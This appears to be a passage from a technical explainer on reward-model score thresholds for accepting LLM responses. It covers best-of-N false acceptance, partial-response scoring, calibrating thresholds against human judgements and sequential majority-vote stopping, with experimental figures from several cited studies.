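A fixed threshold accepts only responses that score at least $\tau$, so unlike the rules so far, it can reject every response to a prompt. The order of the scores must hold across prompts, and one point on the scale must have a known meaning. The sizes of the differences between scores don't matter, because a developer can apply any increasing function to all the scores and to the threshold without changing any decision.

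A threshold that works well for one response can fail when the policy makes many attempts. Suppose every response to a prompt is bad and each has a probability of 0.05 of passing wrongly. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 responses passes is

$$1-0.95^{32}=0.81.$$

If errors were independent, a 5% error rate per response would give an 81% chance of at least one error among 32 responses. To keep this chance at 5%, the developer would need an error rate of only 0.16% per response. But errors are rarely independent, because responses from one policy often share the same mistake. If the reward model treats all 32 responses alike, the chance of an error stays at 5%, so the actual chance usually lies between 5% and 81%.

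More samples also raise the chance that at least one response is good. Suppose one response in 100 is good and always scores higher than the bad ones. The chance of accepting a bad response is then 5% with one sample, 58% with 32 and 13% with 200. False acceptances therefore rise with N over the range that developers can usually generate, and fall only once the sample is likely to include a good response.

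In Rho and Lee's film-review experiment, with a threshold of 0, the number of unacceptable continuations that passed rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. The average true sentiment of the chosen continuations improved, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the increase.

Their guardrail, described earlier, counters it by raising the threshold after each batch of samples. Let $F(s)$ be the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most $s$. The threshold after $N$ samples is the score $\tau_N$ at which

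$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0),$$

or 0 if that is higher. The best of $N$ responses then has the same chance of passing as a single response has with a threshold of 0. In the experiment, this gave 0.26 for four samples, and the 0.60 and 0.75 mentioned earlier for 16 and 32.

To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee sampled 150 continuations for each of 500 review openings. Under their statistical test, an opening counted as hard only if at most one of the 150 scored above 0. A random response to such a prompt therefore has at most a 0.7% chance of passing. Without the correction, the best of 32 would pass up to 19% of the time. The correction lowers this to 0.7% for a single check, but the guardrail checks after 16 samples and again after 32, which raises the chance to about 1.0%. Checking after each of eight batches of four would raise it to 1.8%.

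These rates measure how often the reward model approves a response, whether or not it is right to. Rho and Lee identify hard prompts by the reward model's own scores, so a prompt for which the model wrongly approves many bad responses never counts as hard. This may be why the guardrail still accepted 16% of the bad responses it had to judge in the main test, compared with 54% for plain best-of-32. The average true sentiment fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

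### Accepting part of a response

A developer can save computation by rejecting a poor response before the policy finishes it. Cascade reward sampling does this by scoring a response in segments and resampling any it rejects. In reward-guided speculative decoding, introduced in 2025, a small language model drafts each step of a solution and a reward model scores the draft. If the score is too low, a larger language model writes the step instead.

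Both methods need to know what the score of an unfinished response means. Most reward models learn from complete responses, and an opening that looks weak may still lead to a good answer. To reproduce the distribution of the exponential rule, the score of an opening $s$ has to be

$$V(s)=\beta\log \mathbb E\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\text{ begins with }s\big].$$

Suppose half of the continuations of one opening score 2 and half score −1, while every continuation of another opening scores 1. With $\beta=1$, the values are 1.36 and 1, so the rule should favour the riskier opening, even though its average final score is 0.5. An ordinary reward model is not trained to produce these values.

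Errors also accumulate over the steps. If a method wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, a correct solution of 20 steps has a 36% chance of passing with no step rejected. In reward-guided speculative decoding, a wrong rejection mostly wastes computation, because the larger model writes a replacement. A wrong acceptance can do more damage, since every later step builds on the mistake. A fixed threshold works only if a given score means the same thing at every step and for every prompt, and setting a zero point for complete responses does not ensure this.

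Yuan and colleagues tested two other methods that select partial responses by their scores. ARGS chooses one token at a time, and chunk-level beam search (CBS) keeps the best-scoring partial responses after each chunk of text. The table shows the share of harmful replies to 520 harmful requests and the accuracy on the mathematics problems. The tests used small Llama models, with a different version for each kind of test.

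| Method | Harmful replies | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.0% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Best of 64 | 43.9% | 57.0% | 16.0% |
| ARGS | 26.0% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| CBS | 24.8% | 37.0% | 0.5% |

Selecting partial responses reduced harm more than best-of-64 did but gave much worse results in mathematics. The first few words of a reply often show that it is harmful, but the start of a correct solution may look no better than the start of a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues ran these methods as baselines for their own method, so they may have tuned them less carefully. In a separate timing test, ARGS took 63 seconds per response, while best-of-64 took 7.

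### Showing a response or training on it

When a user is waiting, the system needs one response per prompt or a sensible way to decline. A falsely accepted response reaches the user at once, while a false rejection causes a delay or a refusal. Rho and Lee propose a customer-service chatbot that hands the conversation to a human agent when no response passes, but they did not test it.

In Anthropic's 2022 project, an early reward model chose many of the responses that crowdworkers compared. Ranking the responses was enough for this purpose, because the crowdworkers were there to find faults. A member of the public who relies on the answer would need a rule that can also reject every response.

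A developer selecting training data can drop a prompt that has no acceptable response, but dropping many hard prompts leaves a dataset of easy ones. The policy may also learn to repeat bad responses that are wrongly accepted. This risk is greater when the developer accepts every response above a threshold instead of one per prompt. If 5% of bad responses are accepted, a prompt with 32 bad responses adds 1.6 of them to the dataset on average.

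Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, used a score threshold to guide further training of policies that had already gone through RLHF. They scored one response from each policy to each of 500 prompts. Between 24% and 29% of the responses fell below the threshold, depending on the policy and dataset. They then searched for the preference pairs that had led to these responses and made the reward model unlearn them. Finally, they fine-tuned the policy to raise its new scores on the prompts with rejected responses, while keeping it close to its old behaviour on the others. The training therefore also kept the policy close to any bad responses that had wrongly passed the threshold.

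### Setting a threshold from human judgements

To set a threshold, a developer should collect prompts like those the system will receive and run the whole procedure on them, including best-of-N selection if the system uses it. People then judge the chosen responses without seeing the scores. The developer uses some of the judgements to pick the threshold and the rest to measure its errors, because measuring errors on the same judgements would underestimate them. Judging randomly sampled responses instead would miss the effect of best-of-N, which tends to select responses that the reward model overrates.

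Four rates describe the result:

- the false acceptance rate, or the share of unacceptable responses that pass
- precision, or the share of accepted responses that are acceptable
- recall, or the share of acceptable responses that pass
- the share of prompts left without a response.

A serious weakness can go unnoticed when a rule is judged by a single rate. Rho and Lee's guardrail raised precision from 88.0% to 94.3%, but it left 44% of prompts without an accepted response, compared with 13% for best-of-32 with a threshold of 0.

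Annotators' choices with an outside option can't fully replace separate judgements of each response. Rho and Lee treat a chosen response as acceptable, and treat all the responses as unacceptable when the annotator rejects them all. If the annotator chooses one of two responses, the other gets no label, although it may be acceptable or unacceptable. Error rates from such data therefore leave out many of the responses the rule will be applied to.

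The number of judgements limits how small an error rate a developer can establish. Liu and colleagues set their thresholds after people had judged 50 randomly chosen responses. If about 14 of the 50 were bad and none of them passed, the false acceptance rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires at least 59 bad responses, with none accepted. Showing that it is below the 0.16% needed with 32 independent samples requires about 1,900. Liu and colleagues also used the gap between each response's score and that of a reference response to help sort the 50 into good and bad, so the judgements were not an independent test of the scores.

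Their thresholds illustrate why a developer can't reuse one for a new policy. Using the same dialogue data and reward model, they chose −0.30 for a policy built on OPT 1.3B and 0.58 for one built on Pythia 2.8B. With so few judgements, part of the gap may be chance. But a new policy can also make different mistakes, and if it has trained against the reward model, the reward model may overrate more of its bad responses. A retrained reward model also needs a new threshold, for the reasons given earlier.

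A change in the prompts can make a threshold unsuitable even if the reward model is as accurate as before. Suppose a rule accepts 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If 20% of responses are good, 18% of those accepted are bad. If users start asking harder questions and only 1% of responses are good, 85% of those accepted are bad. Regular human checks of a few accepted and rejected responses would reveal such a change.

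### Stopping when the answers agree

For questions with short final answers, the decision to stop sampling can depend on how consistent the policy's answers are. Singh and Chowdhury group responses by final answer and stop sampling when a statistical test shows that the policy gives one answer more than half of the time. For this test, they keep a running total for each answer, which works like the money of a gambler who bets that the next response will give that answer.

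The total starts at 1 when the answer first appears. Before each new response, the method chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.6. It then multiplies the total by

$$1+\lambda\,(X-\tfrac12),$$

where $X$ is 1 if the new response gives the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. At the highest stake, agreement multiplies the total by 1.8 and disagreement multiplies it by 0.2. If the policy gives the answer at most half of the time, these bets lose or break even on average. The chance that the total ever reaches $K$ is then at most $1/K$, however long the sampling continues.

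For an error limit of $\alpha=0.1$, the first answer to appear must reach a total of 20, the second 60 and the third 120. These thresholds allow error probabilities of $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$ and so on, which add up to $\alpha$ however many answers appear. For any prompt, the probability of ever certifying an answer that lacks a majority is therefore at most 10%, even though the method checks after every response, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

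The test stops after seven responses if they all agree. With ideal stakes, it needs about eight further responses if the policy gives the first answer 90% of the time, and about 150 if it gives that answer 60% of the time. When the test reaches the sampling limit without a decision, the method returns the answer with the most reward-weighted votes and gives no guarantee.

The reward model affects only the stakes and the choice of response to return. To set the stakes, the method normalises the scores for each prompt and gives higher-scoring responses more weight when estimating how common each answer is. This uses the relative differences between scores, but the guarantee holds even if the scores are wrong, so poor scores can only delay a decision. The guarantee assumes that the responses are independent draws from one fixed policy and that a program can tell when two answers are the same.

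Certification shows only that an answer has a majority. If the policy gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the test will usually certify it quickly. In the MATH experiment with a limit of 512 responses, the test certified an answer for 65.2% of the problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. A competing test certified an answer for 85.8% of the problems, and 83.7% of those were correct. Because it also certified answers to harder problems, its lower accuracy doesn't mean that it was worse at recognising correct answers.

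The table shows accuracy and the average number of responses per problem at three sampling limits. The heuristic version of the test uses the same weighted votes but has no guarantee.

| Method | Limit 24 | Limit 128 | Limit 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 71.0%, 24 responses | 70.2%, 128 | 69.8%, 512 |
| Weighted vote, no early stopping | 74.2%, 24 | 77.6%, 128 | 77.8%, 512 |
| Test with guarantee | 74.4%, 15.6 | 77.8%, 57.9 | 78.0%, 196.1 |
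| Heuristic test | 74.6%, 13.2 | 76.4%, 18.0 | 76.4%, 18.1 |

Singh and Chowdhury emphasise the comparison at the highest limit, where their test is 8.2 points more accurate than best-of-N and uses 61.7% fewer responses. Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from the weighted vote, which does nearly as well without the test. The test contributes the saving in responses, but this saving is smaller than it looks, because raising the limit from 128 to 512 more than triples the average number of responses and solves only one more problem out of 500. At the highest limit, the heuristic version solves eight fewer problems than the guaranteed test but uses less than a tenth as many responses.
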